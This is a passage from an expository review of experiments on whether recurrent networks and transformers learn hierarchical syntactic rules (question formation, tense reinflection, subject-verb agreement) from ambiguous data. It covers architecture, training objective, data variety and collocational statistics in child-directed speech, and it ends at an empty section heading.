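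Only the GRU with attention strongly preferred the main clause's auxiliary. To find out what distinguished it, McCoy and colleagues trained simple classifiers to recover particular words from the encoder's last hidden state. For the GRU with attention, a classifier could recover the main clause's auxiliary but did poorly on the fourth word of the sentence, whose grammatical role varies. Classifiers could recover both words for the LSTMs and the plain GRU. As Frank and Mathis had suspected, networks may have more difficulty ignoring word order than representing structure.

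The full questions were less convincing. Only 3% of the outputs from the GRU with attention moved the main clause's auxiliary to the front and deleted it from its original place. Another 21% began with that auxiliary but also left both auxiliaries in their original places, as in *could his newt who can giggle could swim*. The children in Crain and Nakayama's study often did the same. In 24%, the GRU began with the main clause's auxiliary but deleted the other one, as in *could his newt who giggle could swim*, an error those children never made.

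### Nine designs and a hundred starts

In *Does syntax need to grow on trees?* (2020), McCoy, Frank and Linzen then turned from the cues in the data to the design of the network. Their grammar had 75 words and the agreeing auxiliaries, and the 100,000 training examples again included no deciding questions. They tested the three recurrent units with no attention, content-based attention or location-based attention. In content-based attention, the decoder compares its own state with the encoder's states at each position in the statement before choosing which positions to use, while in location-based attention it chooses without that comparison.

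The table shows how often the first word was the main clause's auxiliary. Each value is the median across 100 networks that differed only in random seed.

| Recurrent unit | No attention | Location-based | Content-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRN | failed the basic task | 0.43 | 0.64 |
| GRU | 0.01 | 0.78 | 0.17 |
| LSTM | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

Only two of the nine combinations favoured the hierarchical rule. The SRN with location-based attention had almost no bias, choosing the first auxiliary 45% of the time. The other informative combinations mostly followed the linear rule. Content-based attention made SRNs more hierarchical than location-based attention did, but it had the opposite effect on GRUs, so neither kind of attention consistently favours the hierarchical rule.

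Accuracy also varied widely between seeds, which the medians don't show. For SRNs with content-based attention, it ranged from 0.17 to 0.90. In the 2018 study, most LSTMs with attention had very low accuracy, but one was nearly perfect.

One cause of the gap between GRUs and LSTMs appears to be whether a unit can count. An LSTM updates its memory c as follows, where g is new content between −1 and 1, and f and i are gates between 0 and 1:

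c(t) = f · c(t−1) + i · g

If f, i and g all stay close to 1, the memory grows by about 1 with every word and so records the word's position. That makes a rule about the first auxiliary easier to represent. McCoy and colleagues built a modified LSTM that divides both gates by their sum:

c(t) = [f / (f + i)] · c(t−1) + [i / (f + i)] · g

The memory is now a weighted average and can't grow without limit. With location-based attention, this change raised the LSTM's accuracy on the withheld questions from 0.05 to 0.43. When the team removed the corresponding limit from the GRU, its accuracy fell from 0.78 to 0.54. The limit isn't defined in terms of phrases or clauses, but adding or removing it changed how often the networks followed a rule about them.

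### Tense reinflection

A network might choose the main clause's auxiliary for reasons specific to questions, such as common word sequences. McCoy and colleagues therefore added a second task, tense reinflection, in which a network reads a past-tense sentence and either repeats it or changes it to the present. English past-tense verbs like *swam* do not show number, so to form the present the network must choose between *swims* and *swim*.

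The training sentences fit both the subject rule and the nearest-noun rule. Test sentences like *my zebra by the yaks swam* distinguish the two, because in the present tense the subject rule gives *swims* and the nearest-noun rule gives *swim*. A network with a general preference for hierarchical rules should use the hierarchical rule both here and in question formation.

No network that read the words in order did so. The two combinations that had preferred the hierarchical rule for questions each had a median accuracy of 0.00 on the new task, and none of the others exceeded 0.04. An LSTM variant whose design encourages it to build an implicit tree also failed, scoring 0.05 on each task.

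The question data in the first task included agreement across an intervening noun, a cue that had made networks generalize more hierarchically in 2018. The tense data in the second task could not include this cue because it would have revealed the rule being tested. The failures are good evidence that these networks have no strong bias of their own toward hierarchical structure, but they do not show that a cue elsewhere in the language would be useless.

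McCoy and colleagues also tested networks whose computation follows a tree. The encoder combines the vectors of two neighbouring parts into one vector for the phrase they form, repeating this until one vector represents the whole sentence. The decoder does the reverse, splitting each phrase into its parts until it reaches words. The encoder reduces the subject, however long, to a single vector before combining it with the rest of the sentence.

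Tree-based networks given the correct trees chose the hierarchical rule in both tasks. They also produced 69% of the withheld questions exactly right, while all the other networks were close to 0%. Two controls tested the shape of the computation separately from the information in the trees. One gave an ordinary GRU brackets that marked the phrases, and the other gave a tree-based network trees that always branched to the right, regardless of the grammar.

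| Network, without attention | Questions | Tense |
|---|---|---|
| GRU reading words in order | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| The same, with brackets around phrases | 0.35 | 0.00 |
| Tree-based GRU, every tree branching right | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Tree-based GRU, correct trees | 0.99 | 0.94 |

Neither the correct phrases as input nor a tree-shaped computation was enough on its own. The successful network was given the correct analysis of every sentence. A child would have to work out those analyses, perhaps from intonation or meaning, before this kind of preference could help.

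### Preference and ability

Tree-based GRUs can learn a linear rule as well as a hierarchical one. McCoy and colleagues tested this by adding training examples that fit only the hierarchical rule for some networks and only the linear rule for others. Tree-based and ordinary GRUs both reached 100% on the first word of questions, whichever rule the examples supported. On tense, the tree-based networks reached 99% and the ordinary ones 91%, again for both rules.

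The ambiguous datasets thus measure which rule a learner prefers when the data fit both. A score of 0.01 means that the plain GRU strongly prefers the linear rule, although it can easily learn the other one from examples. Chomsky's argument is about this preference, so it is the right quantity to measure. Its relevance to children depends on whether their data really are ambiguous, and even a few sentences that fit only one rule might change the outcome.

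In 2018, McCoy and colleagues took the GRU with attention as evidence that a learner does not need an innate restriction to hierarchical rules. In 2020, the same design failed on tense, and they concluded that a preference like children's probably requires explicit syntactic structure. That conclusion applies to recurrent networks trained on these particular sentences. Some transformers have since learned the hierarchical rules from the same two datasets without being given trees.

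Children learn many constructions at once, so evidence from one might help them choose the rule for another. To test this, the team trained plain GRUs on both tasks together, with examples that distinguished between the two rules for only one task. Such examples for tense raised accuracy on questions only from 0.01 to 0.09, and those for questions raised accuracy on tense from 0.04 to 0.17. When the tense sentences also had auxiliaries, as in *my zebras by the yak did read*, accuracy on tense rose to 0.99, while accuracy on questions stayed at 0.01.

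McCoy and colleagues doubt that the jump reflects knowledge of how to form questions. The question data included sentences to repeat, such as *my zebras by the yak do read*, that show the verb form the tense task requires. The tense data contained no comparable examples of questions. The networks could therefore have learned agreement from those repeated sentences without connecting the two tasks.

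Both datasets also lack intonation and any link between sentences and the world. Fitz and Chang (2017) observe that both nativists and researchers who rely on word statistics look for the source of the question rule within language. They propose instead that the rule comes from the structure of meaning. *How poor is the stimulus?* (2023) still uses only text, but replaces the artificial grammar's sentences with transcripts of real speech to children.

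## What leads a transformer to the hierarchical rule

Between 2021 and 2023, two research teams trained transformers on McCoy and colleagues' question and tense datasets and came to opposite conclusions. Each layer of a transformer, the network type behind current language models, recomputes a vector for every word from a weighted average of other words' vectors. The network calculates these weights, known as attention, from the words themselves. Unlike a recurrent network, it has no memory that it updates word by word.

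Petty and Frank (2021), in *Transformers Generalize Linearly*, trained small encoder-decoder transformers. When turning a statement whose subject contained a relative clause into a question, the median network began the question with the main clause's auxiliary 0.03% of the time. It almost always moved the first auxiliary instead, and results hardly differed across the ten random seeds. In tense reinflection, the transformers mostly made the verb agree with the nearest noun.

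A new negation task, turning *the bird will sing* into *the bird will not sing*, gave the same result. In the negated training examples, clauses like *because the cat will swim* appeared only after the main clause, so "negate the first verb" and "negate the main verb" both fit. Every type of network negated the first verb. Petty and Frank also tested how networks interpret the reflexive in sentences like *the boy by the king sees himself*, which Frank and Petty had left open. Transformers and GRUs overwhelmingly chose the nearer noun, *king*, while LSTMs without attention chose the subject in a median of 65.8% of cases. Petty and Frank concluded that transformers do well on tests of English syntax mainly because of their huge training sets.

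Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, trained transformers for 300,000 steps, continuing long after the models had mastered the familiar kinds of sentence. At the best depth, average accuracy on the disambiguating test rose from under 40% to about 90% for questions, and from under 50% to about 80% for tense. They called this late improvement structural grokking, after an earlier finding that networks can suddenly improve on new data long after learning their training data.

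They attributed the earlier failures to early stopping, the common practice of ending training once accuracy on held-out sentences stops improving. Those sentences came from the same ambiguous distribution as the training data, so accuracy on them did not show that a network was still changing from one rule to the other. Success also depended on depth. Most seeds succeeded at intermediate depths, but few or none did in the shallowest networks (2 layers) and the deepest (10 layers).

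### Predicting every word

The two teams also differed in what their networks had to predict. Petty and Frank's transformers received the statement and had to predict only the output. Murty and colleagues trained language models, which had to predict every word of the statement as well. Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, tested whether this matters by comparing five training objectives:

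| Objective | What the network learns to predict |
|---|---|
| Language modelling | every word of the statement and the question |
| Sequence-to-sequence | the question, using an encoder and a decoder |
| Prefix language modelling | the question, using a single network |
| Classification | one label, such as the question's first auxiliary |
| Cloze completion | the auxiliaries missing from certain positions |

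For a statement and question that together have 21 words and symbols, s₁ to s₂₁, the language-modelling loss is:

−Σ log p(sᵢ | s₁, …, sᵢ₋₁), for i from 1 to 21

The sequence-to-sequence loss includes only the terms from 12 to 21, which belong to the question.

The five tasks were English questions, German questions, passives, tense reinflection, and a simpler agreement task in which the network continued a present-tense sentence with the right verb form. None of the networks was pretrained on natural text, which can itself favour the hierarchical rule. Nearly all the networks reached about 100% on familiar sentences, but only those trained on language modelling had high accuracy on the disambiguating tests in all five tasks. Their accuracy averaged about 75% over five seeds for English questions and for tense reinflection, and some seeds reached 100%.

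Sequence-to-sequence training also did well on tense, but this may be misleading. The first noun in these sentences is always the subject, so a network can score perfectly by making the verb agree with the first noun. Ahuja and colleagues found that a simple classifier could recover each word's grammatical category with 99% accuracy from the language model's vectors, but only 50% from the sequence-to-sequence network's.

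Prefix language modelling is the closest comparison, because one version differed from language modelling only in leaving the statement out of the loss. On English questions, its best average was 60%, compared with 76% for language modelling. With some settings it matched language modelling on German questions and passives, so predicting the statement helps but is not always necessary. The objective also affected a recurrent network, a GRU, which generalised hierarchically on English questions when trained as a language model but not when trained on sequence-to-sequence. McCoy and colleagues' recurrent networks had all used sequence-to-sequence training, so their preference for the linear rule was partly due to the objective.

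A likely reason is agreement. To predict the plural auxiliary after *see* in *the newts that the yak does see don't sleep*, a language model has to identify *newts* as the subject. A network that only has to produce the output can copy *don't* from the statement.

### Two rules in one network

Each layer of a transformer contains several attention heads, which calculate separate sets of attention weights. Ahuja and colleagues' question networks each had 48 heads across all layers. To find out whether one network could contain both rules, the team searched for heads to switch off while leaving the rest unchanged.

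After 15,000 training steps, one network followed the hierarchical rule on 30% of the test questions. Switching off some of its attention heads raised this to 100%. Switching off a different set lowered it to 0%, but the network still got familiar sentences right, as a network with the linear rule would. The search could find the linear subnetwork from about step 6,000 and the hierarchical one from about step 9,000, when the full network still followed the hierarchical rule on only 5% of the test questions. Both subnetworks usually remained detectable until the end of training.

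The search for the hierarchical subnetwork probably did not create the rule it found, although it used 100 test sentences with their correct answers. The same search found neither rule in untrained networks. When the team added 10,000 training examples that fit only the hierarchical rule, none of 128 search settings found a linear subnetwork.

Hierarchical generalisation may not require separate subnetworks, though. In networks with one head per layer, the search on average found neither subnetwork, but the full networks averaged 70% on the test questions, compared with 60% for networks with four heads per layer.

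### A simplicity argument for the hierarchical rule

"Move the first auxiliary" sounds simpler than a rule that refers to clauses. But a language model has to account for whole sentences, and the simplest grammar for whole sentences may be hierarchical. Ahuja and colleagues tested this idea on the simpler agreement task, using a Bayesian method that Perfors and colleagues had applied to child-directed speech:

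1. They wrote a context-free grammar in which verbs agree with their subjects, and a regular grammar, which builds sentences from left to right, in which verbs agree with the nearest noun.
2. They kept only the sentence types that both grammars generate. A sentence type is a sequence of categories, such as determiner, singular noun, verb. Each grammar generates 180 types, and 120 are common to both.
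3. They gave each grammar a prior probability that is higher for simpler grammars.
4. They calculated the likelihood, which is the probability that the grammar would generate the 120 shared types.
5. They multiplied the prior by the likelihood. The result is proportional to the posterior probability, so the grammar with the highest result has the best balance of simplicity and fit.

The prior of a grammar G is:

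p(G) = p(n) · Πₖ [ p(Pₖ) · p(θₖ) · Πᵢ p(Rₖᵢ) ]

Here n is the number of abstract symbols, Pₖ the number of rules for symbol k, θₖ the probabilities of those rules, and Rₖᵢ what the i-th rule produces. The researchers set the factor p(n) to (1/2)ⁿ, so it halves with each additional symbol, and treated the number of rules per symbol the same way.

The comparison also includes two extreme grammars. The flat grammar lists every sentence type separately, and the one-state grammar lets any category follow any other. The table gives natural logarithms, so the prior and likelihood sum to the total, and values closer to zero are better.

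| Measure | Hierarchical | Linear | Flat | One-state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior, 120 types | −367 | −619 | −4567 | −58 |
| Likelihood, 120 types | −639 | −616 | −574 | −2297 |
| Total, 120 types | **−1006** | −1235 | −5141 | −2355 |
| Prior, 12 types | −169 | −190 | −281 | −51 |
| Likelihood, 12 types | −34 | −30 | −30 | −121 |
| Total, 12 types | −203 | −220 | −311 | **−172** |

For the 120 types, the linear grammar fits slightly better than the hierarchical one, by 23. But it needs 41 abstract symbols and 63 rules, while the hierarchical grammar needs 25 and 38, so its prior score is 252 worse. Overall, the hierarchical grammar scores better by 229. Transformers trained on 50,000 sentences of these types made the main verb agree with its subject nearly 100% of the time. Using the first noun to determine agreement gets every verb right in only 33% of the test sentences. The transformers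 did much better, so they had not merely learned that strategy.

The team then used smaller grammars that share only 12 sentence types. For these data, the one-state grammar ranks first, although it has no agreement rule. Transformers trained on 50,000 sentences of the 12 types scored about 50%, with no preference for either rule. Networks with only two layers, however, followed the linear rule.

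The match between the grammar comparison and the networks is suggestive, but it rests on two datasets. The smaller dataset also lacks relative clauses, so it is unclear whether the networks lost their preference because of the lower variety or the missing clauses. The size of the hierarchical grammar's advantage also depends on how compactly the linear grammar is written. After a program merged redundant symbols in both grammars, the gap shrank from 229 to 67, but their ranking stayed the same.

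Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, object that the account does not explain why networks learn the linear rule first, or why different seeds lead to different rules. They look for the explanation in the training data.

### Centre-embedded sentences in the copying task

Qin and colleagues kept the question examples from McCoy and colleagues' data and varied only the statements that the network had to copy. They trained language models from 50 random seeds on each version. One version had no copying examples. In another, the copied sentences were all right-branching, as in *my unicorn does move the dogs that do wait*. In the last, they were all centre-embedded, with a relative clause between the subject and its verb, as in *my unicorn who doesn't sing does move*.

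Every run scored 100% on the kinds of sentence seen in training. On the disambiguating test, none of the 50 seeds produced a network that had learned the hierarchical rule in either version without centre-embedded sentences. The networks strongly favoured the hierarchical rule when all the copied sentences were centre-embedded.

The networks that copied only right-branching sentences scored about 25%, as expected from guessing among the four auxiliaries, so they had not learned the linear rule either. Their training data contained no subjects with relative clauses, and they may have failed because the input was unfamiliar. Networks for which 1% of the copied sentences (500 of 50,000) were centre-embedded provide a better comparison. These networks consistently scored 0%, which means that they applied the linear rule. Exposure to subjects with relative clauses is therefore not enough by itself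 to lead a network to the hierarchical rule.

Qin and colleagues explain the effect in terms of next-word prediction. In a right-branching sentence, the subject is close to its verb, so the last few words are enough to predict the verb's number. In a centre-embedded sentence, a clause of varying length with its own verb comes between the subject and the main verb. Tracking which words form a phrase then becomes more efficient than relying on nearby words.

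For tense reinflection, the researchers could put centre-embedded sentences in the main task, because these fit both rules when all the nouns have the same number, as in *the keys that unlock the cabinets are here*. The other training sentences had a prepositional phrase instead, as in *the keys to the cabinets are here*. The researchers varied the share of centre-embedded sentences from 5% to 95% and kept the total number of sentences constant.

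When the share of relative clauses in training was 5%, most seeds scored below chance on test sentences like *the keys to the cabinet are here* and around chance on those with a relative clause. At 50%, most seeds succeeded on both. Relative clauses in training thus also changed how the networks handled prepositional phrases. But the subject is always the first noun in these test sentences too, so the scores don't rule out that the networks learned to make the verb agree with the first noun.

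### Runs that do not settle on a rule

Many of the networks kept changing their answers on the disambiguating test while their accuracy on familiar sentences stayed perfect. Qin and colleagues tested each network every 2,000 steps and measured its instability by total variation:

TV = (1/|T|) · Σ |Accₜ − Accₜ₋₁|

Accₜ is the accuracy on the disambiguating test at checkpoint t, and |T| is the number of checkpoints. A run of 300,000 steps has about 150 checkpoints. If its accuracy climbs steadily from 0% to 100%, its total variation is about 0.007. If its accuracy jumps up or down by 30 percentage points from each checkpoint to the next, its total variation is 0.30.

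The researchers then trained models from 50 random seeds on each of five mixtures of right-branching and centre-embedded copying sentences. In every mixture, the stable runs ended at either 0% or 100%. With 10% right-branching sentences, some stable runs learned the linear rule completely and others the hierarchical rule, even though they differed only in their seed. The unstable runs ended in between and were more common when the mixture contained substantial amounts of both kinds of sentence.

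Ahuja and colleagues' average of 75% for questions therefore does not mean that a typical network applies the hierarchical rule three-quarters of the time. If a run is unstable, even its own score depends on when training ends.

Competition between the two kinds of sentence may also explain structural grokking. When networks were trained on McCoy and colleagues' original copying data, which contain both kinds, accuracy on the disambiguating test first fell to 0% in every run, then rose with large swings in many of them. Qin and colleagues argue that without this competition, a network adopts one rule immediately and does not shift later.

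### The number of different trees

Two sentences have the same syntax tree if they differ only in their words, like *my unicorn loves her rabbit* and *your zebra eats some apples*. Qin and colleagues varied how many different trees occurred among 50,000 centre-embedded copying sentences:

| Different trees | Typical result |
|---|---|
| fewer than 5 | stable training, but no general rule |
| 5 to 20 | unstable training |
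| 50 or more | stable training and the hierarchical rule |

They repeated the experiment with copying data that were 99% right-branching, varying the trees only in the remaining 1%. The pattern was the same, except that the networks with the most variety learned the linear rule. Variety therefore seems to determine whether a network learns a general rule, while the share of centre-embedded sentences determines which one. This is consistent with Ahuja and colleagues' finding that transformers tended to follow the hierarchical rule after training on 120 sentence types but not after training on 12.

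When all the copied sentences had the same tree, the network applied the hierarchical rule to test sentences with that tree or a similar one, but its accuracy fell to about 25% as the test trees became less similar. When the copied sentences had five different trees, accuracy no longer depended on how similar the test tree was to them.

### An indirect cue or a leaked answer

The centre-embedded copying sentences have the same structure as the statements in the question test, so they might reveal the correct answers. Ahuja and colleagues found that removing the copying examples sharply lowered accuracy on the question test but hardly changed accuracy on the tense test. They suggest that without these examples, the question test contains a structure the network has never seen, while the tense test still contains only familiar structures.

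However, a copied statement does not show which auxiliary to move, because both question rules fit it equally well. If it did, the 500 copied statements in the 1% condition should have pushed networks towards the hierarchical rule, but those networks learned the linear one. The results on variety suggest that what a network learns from copying depends on how many different trees the data contain. With a single tree, copying seems to teach the network how to treat particular sentence patterns that reappear in the test. With many trees, the network also applies the hierarchical rule to patterns it has not copied, so the copied sentences are better described as an indirect cue.

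This cue is relevant to Chomsky's argument, which assumes that children rarely hear the deciding questions but not that they never hear statements with a relative clause in the subject. Qin and colleagues compare their result with David Lightfoot's 1989 proposal that children can learn a rule from simple examples if the rest of their input is rich. Their networks extended a rule learned from simpler questions after copying more complex statements. But copying made up half of the training examples, and children don't get labels for whether to copy a sentence or turn it into a question.

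### Meaning as a training signal

Children also receive evidence about what sentences mean. Yedetore and Kim (2024), in *Semantic Training Signals Promote Hierarchical Syntactic Generalization in Transformers*, trained the network on question formation and copying, and added a third task, translating statements into logical formulas. For example, *the newt does sleep* became Sleep(ιx.Newt(x)), where ιx means "the x such that". Some of the translated statements had a relative clause in the subject, but the question examples remained ambiguous.

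With sequence-to-sequence training and early stopping, networks trained without meaning chose the main clause's auxiliary in 5% of the test questions. Those that also learned to translate chose it in 60%. Both figures are averages over ten runs. When Yedetore and Kim extended training to 300,000 steps, the sequence-to-sequence networks with meaning mostly stayed above 75% after the first 10,000. Language models trained with meaning also moved to the hierarchical rule much sooner than those trained without it, and differed less between seeds.

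The formulas may contain a hint about the question rule. *The newts who do fly don't see the yak* becomes:

¬See(ιx.Newt(x) ∧ Fly(x), ιy.Yak(y))

The negation sign ¬ comes from *don't*, the main clause's auxiliary, and stands at the front of the formula, as *don't* does in the question. Yedetore and Kim built versions without negation to examine this problem, and conclude overall that meaning helps. They note that their formulas are idealised, since children do not receive such precise representations and must infer meaning from sources like what they see.

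### Adding a stack

Another approach is to give the network a stack, a memory that returns the most recently stored item first. This suits clauses inside clauses. A parser can store the main subject on the stack when a relative clause begins, process that clause's own subject and verb, and then find the main subject on top again when the main verb arrives.

An ordinary stack either adds or removes an item, which leaves backpropagation nothing to adjust gradually. In *Bearing Syntactic Fruit with Stack-Augmented Neural Networks*, DuSell and Cotterell (2025) used stacks that perform several actions at once, with weights the network learns to set. The simpler kind, a superposition stack, blends the results of adding an item, removing one and doing nothing. A nondeterministic stack tracks many possible sequences of actions, and therefore several possible analyses of a sentence. The researchers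 replaced ordinary attention with these stacks in one or two of a transformer's five layers and gave the networks no syntax trees.

The table shows the average probability that the networks gave to each answer in question formation, over five runs per design.

| Transformer | Whole question, hierarchical | Whole question, linear | First word, hierarchical |
|---|---|---|---|
| No stack | 0.5% | 11.2% | 64.5% |
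| One superposition stack | 3.9% | 20.2% | 32.5% |
| One nondeterministic stack | 31.8% | 1.8% | 73.2% |
| Two nondeterministic stacks | 19.1% | 6.7% | 86.2% |

The 31.8% is notable because McCoy and colleagues' networks had almost never produced the whole question correctly, except for a tree-based design that received the correct syntax trees. But the 31.8% result varied widely across runs of the same design, with a standard deviation of 19 percentage points.

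DuSell and Cotterell used early stopping, so the stacks did not need very long training to have an effect. Even the transformer without a stack gave the first word predicted by the hierarchical rule an average probability of 64.5%, with a standard deviation of 25 points. Early stopping therefore does not always lead to the linear rule, contrary to what one might expect from Murty and colleagues' explanation.

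Designs meant to capture phrases do not always help. *Tree Transformers are an Ineffective Model of Syntactic Constituency* (2024) reached a negative conclusion about one such design, the Tree Transformer. The benefit of adding a stack depended on the task. In a version of tense reinflection where only the auxiliary *do* changes, one nondeterministic stack raised the hierarchical score from 14.5% to 47.6%, still below the 52.3% for the linear rule. With two stacks, the hierarchical score was only 16.7%.

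## How predictable a verb's subject must be for agreement to be learned

In English text, the subject of "bark" is nearly always a dog, because dogs do nearly all the barking in real life. The six-rule grammar has no such imbalance. Hobbs and McCoy tested whether such imbalances can teach a learner which noun a verb agrees with, even if no training sentence contradicts the nearest-noun rule.

The proposed mechanism is called collocational bootstrapping. A collocation is a pair of words that often occur together, and bootstrapping means using observable patterns to work out hidden grammatical structure. In *the dog on the couch barks*, the verb could belong with *dog* or with *couch*. Over many sentences, *barks* occurs with *dog* far more often than with *couch*, which suggests that *dog* and *barks* are the related pair. After finding many such pairs, the learner can form a rule based on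 the positions of the words rather than the words themselves, so the rule also covers nouns and verbs that have never occurred together.

A child could use collocational bootstrapping alongside three other kinds, which start from different observations. In semantic bootstrapping, the child infers words' grammatical roles from their meanings. In prosodic bootstrapping, the child uses pauses and intonation, which tend to mark the edges of phrases. In distributional bootstrapping, the learner groups words that occur in similar contexts, as Elman's 1990 network did with nouns and verbs. This yields categories of words, whereas collocational bootstrapping yields relations between them.

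Hobbs and McCoy had no guarantee that their mechanism could work, because its two steps need opposite kinds of data. If every verb had only one subject, a learner could easily identify the related pairs, but it could memorise them without forming a rule. A rule would be the only compact solution if every noun were equally likely with every verb, but the learner would then have no evidence of which noun the rule should refer to. They therefore look for a level of predictability that allows both steps.

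### A grammar with adjustable pairings

The grammar has 40 noun stems and 40 verb stems, each with a singular and a plural form. The only determiner is *the*, the prepositions are *by* and *near*, and sentences follow four templates:

| Template | Example |
|---|---|
| subject, verb | *the singer sings* |
| subject, phrase, verb | *the singer by the dancer sings* |
| phrase, subject, verb | *by the dancer the singer sings* |
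| phrase, subject, phrase, verb | *by the swimmer the singer by the dancer sings* |

To generate a sentence, a program makes up to three choices:

1. It picks one of the 80 verb forms, all equally likely.
2. It picks a subject of the same number from the 30 nouns allowed with that verb. Each verb has its own ranking of these nouns, and the noun at rank r has a probability proportional to 1/r^α.
3. It fills any prepositional phrase with a noun of the same number, drawn evenly from the same 30.

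The other ten nouns never occur in a sentence with that verb, so they are available for testing new combinations.

The rankings are arranged in a circle. Verb 0's most common subject is noun 0, then noun 1 and so on, while verb 1's ranking starts with noun 1. Every noun is therefore the most common subject of exactly one verb. Changing α changes which nouns accompany which verbs but keeps all nouns equally frequent overall. This removes a likely confound, since networks often do better on frequent words.

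*Singer* is the most common subject of *sings* only because the pairing makes the sentences easier for people to read. The networks receive each word as an arbitrary code, so they cannot detect the shared stem or the plural ending.

All the nouns in each training sentence match in number, so the data fit four rules equally well: the verb could agree with its subject, the nearest noun, the first noun or the majority of the nouns.

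Each corpus had 12,000 different sentences, of which 9,600 were for training. The learner was a two-layer GPT-2-style transformer with about 1.6 million parameters, and it made four passes through the training sentences in 1,200 steps. Hobbs and McCoy used 31 values of α, from 0 to 3 in steps of 0.1, and added a case in which each verb had only one subject. With ten runs per setting, they trained 320 networks.

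### What the exponent means

With 30 possible subjects, the probability of the subject at rank r is:

p(r) = K / r^α, where K = 1 / (1/1^α + 1/2^α + … + 1/30^α)

At α = 1.4, the sum in the denominator is about 2.47, so the most common subject has a probability of 1/2.47, or 41%. The second most common has a probability of 41% divided by 2^1.4, or about 15%, and the thirtieth has 0.3%. The table gives these figures for other values of α. The third column assumes 120 training sentences per verb form, which is the average. The last column gives the subject's perplexity, the effective number of equally likely choices.

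| α | Commonest subject | Subjects expected at least once in 120 sentences | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 30 | 30 |
| 1 | 25% | 30 | 17 |
| 1.4 | 41% | 16 | 10 |
| 2 | 62% | 8 | 4 |
| 3 | 83% | 4 | 2 |
| one subject per verb | 100% | 1 | 1 |

A language model reads from left to right, so it must predict the verb after seeing the subject. Because the rankings are circular, the percentages are the same in that direction. At α = 1.4, a subject's most common verb follows it 41% of the time if the sentence has no other noun. A noun in a prepositional phrase is much less informative about the verb. It never occurs with ten of the verbs, and the other 30 are equally likely, at about 3% each.

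At α = 0, the program draws subjects and prepositional nouns from the same 30 nouns in the same way, so counting how often nouns and verbs occur together cannot reveal which noun the verb belongs with. When α is above zero, the subject helps predict which verb comes next, and its advantage over the other nouns grows with α.

### Four tests

Hobbs and McCoy tested the networks on four sets of 1,000 minimal pairs, all with a prepositional phrase on each side of the subject. The sets differed in whether the subject and verb had occurred together in training (seen) or not (unseen), and in whether the nouns in the prepositional phrases, the distractors, matched the subject in number. In the unseen sets, the distractors had not occurred with the verb in training either. For example, *By the protectors the trader by the teachers trades* has a seen subject-verb combination and distractors that don't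 match the subject.

| Test | Low α | α about 1.4 | High α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seen, matching | near 100% | near 100% | near 100% |
| Unseen, matching | high | high, starting to fall | lower |
| Seen, mismatching | poor | high | near 100% |
| Unseen, mismatching | poor | near 100% | poor |

Networks trained with low values of α fail on mismatching distractors because all the nouns in a training sentence have the same number as the verb, so there is little to distinguish the subject from the others. In the test, a singular subject appears between two plural distractors, so a network that follows the first noun, the nearest noun or the majority chooses the wrong verb form.

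As α rises, predicting the verb requires attention to the subject. The networks plausibly succeed because they learn to use the subject's position to choose between *trades* and *sings*, and then use the same position to choose between *trades* and *trade*. Similarly, in experiments by Cleeremans and colleagues, a weak statistical link inside a string helped a network retain the first letter until it had to use it.

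High values of α make the network worse at handling unseen pairs. At α = 3, the two most common subjects account for 94% of a verb's sentences, so different singular nouns rarely occur as subjects of the same verb. The training data then provide less evidence that these nouns form one class, and the network can rely on individual pairs instead. Elman's network used *boy* in a new position only because *boy* shared many contexts with other human nouns.

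Memorised pairs also explain why networks trained at high α do so well on seen pairs with mismatching distractors. A network that has stored *trader* with *trades* can ignore *protectors* and *teachers* without having learned agreement. Only a test that combines unseen pairs with mismatching distractors rules out both memorisation and the simple alternatives to the subject rule. On that test, accuracy peaked near 100% at an α of about 1.4 and fell on either side. For the average to be that high, nearly all ten networks must have succeeded.

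The test cannot show how general the learned rule is, though. In all 4,000 pairs, the subject is the second of three nouns and the fifth word of the sentence, so a network could pass by making a verb in ninth place agree with the fifth word. Sentences with two phrases after the subject, such as *the driver by the writers near the singers hunts*, would help distinguish this rule from agreement with the subject.

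Because each corpus must contain 12,000 different sentences, the most predictable corpora consist almost entirely of longer sentences, including ones that follow the template used in the tests. With 30 subjects for each of 80 verb forms, the grammar allows 2,400 different sentences without a prepositional phrase, but with one subject per verb form it allows only 80, or 0.7% of the corpus. More training on the test template should help, so it is unlikely to have caused the failures at high α, but it may have contributed to the good results on seen pairs.

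### Subjects in speech to children

Hobbs and McCoy analysed the English transcripts in CHILDES to find out how predictable subjects are in the speech that children hear. They used 4.7 million utterances addressed to children up to eight years old. Mothers spoke about 59% of these and investigators 32%. A parser, a program that identifies grammatical relations, found 2.8 million subject–verb pairs.

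They took the 100 most frequent verbs, each occurring at least 2,396 times, and ranked each verb's subjects by frequency. They averaged the share of the most common subject over all 100 verbs, then did the same for each lower rank. They then tried every α from 0 to 3 in steps of 0.01 and kept the one whose predicted shares had the smallest mean squared error. The best fit was α = 1.43, very close to the value at which the networks had performed best.

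The exponent was 1.46 in speech to children in their first year and between 1.37 and 1.44 from the ages of one to five. It then fell to 1.28, 1.23 and 1.25 in the last three years. The amount of data does not explain the fall, because the first year supplied about as many pairs (114,000) as the sixth (121,000). Adults apparently use a wider range of subjects with each verb when they talk to older children.

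Hobbs and McCoy warn against drawing strong conclusions from the closeness of 1.4 and 1.43, because their sentences differ so much from real speech. Their vocabulary is tiny, every verb shows number, and prepositional phrases before the verb are probably far too common. Real speech also contains some sentences that distinguish between the rules, and slips in which speakers make the verb agree with the wrong noun. They also note that children, and networks trained on child-directed speech, make more agreement errors than the favourable exponent suggests.

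The exponent also measures how steep a verb's distribution of subjects is, which may not reflect how well the subject predicts the verb. The parser's label for subjects covers pronouns as well as nouns, and utterances such as *you put the block on* and *I got you a pencil* suggest that *you* and *I* are among the most common subjects of many verbs. Suppose that 60% of the subjects of both *want* and *see* were *you*, 30% were *I* and 10% were *it*. Each verb would have a steep distribution of subjects, but the subject would not help predict which of the two verbs came next.

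This cannot happen in the synthetic grammar, because each noun is the most common subject of only one verb. A high α there always means that particular nouns and verbs are strongly associated. In CHILDES, it may be partly due to a few pronouns that are common everywhere. One could check this by shuffling the subjects among the verbs and fitting the curve again. If the shuffled pairs also gave a value near 1.43, we could infer little about collocations from the match. It would be more useful to measure directly how much the subject reduces uncertainty about the verb.

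The fitting method adds to this concern because squared error depends mostly on the largest shares. The first few ranks, where pronouns are likely to be, therefore largely determine the best α.

### Would the best value move?

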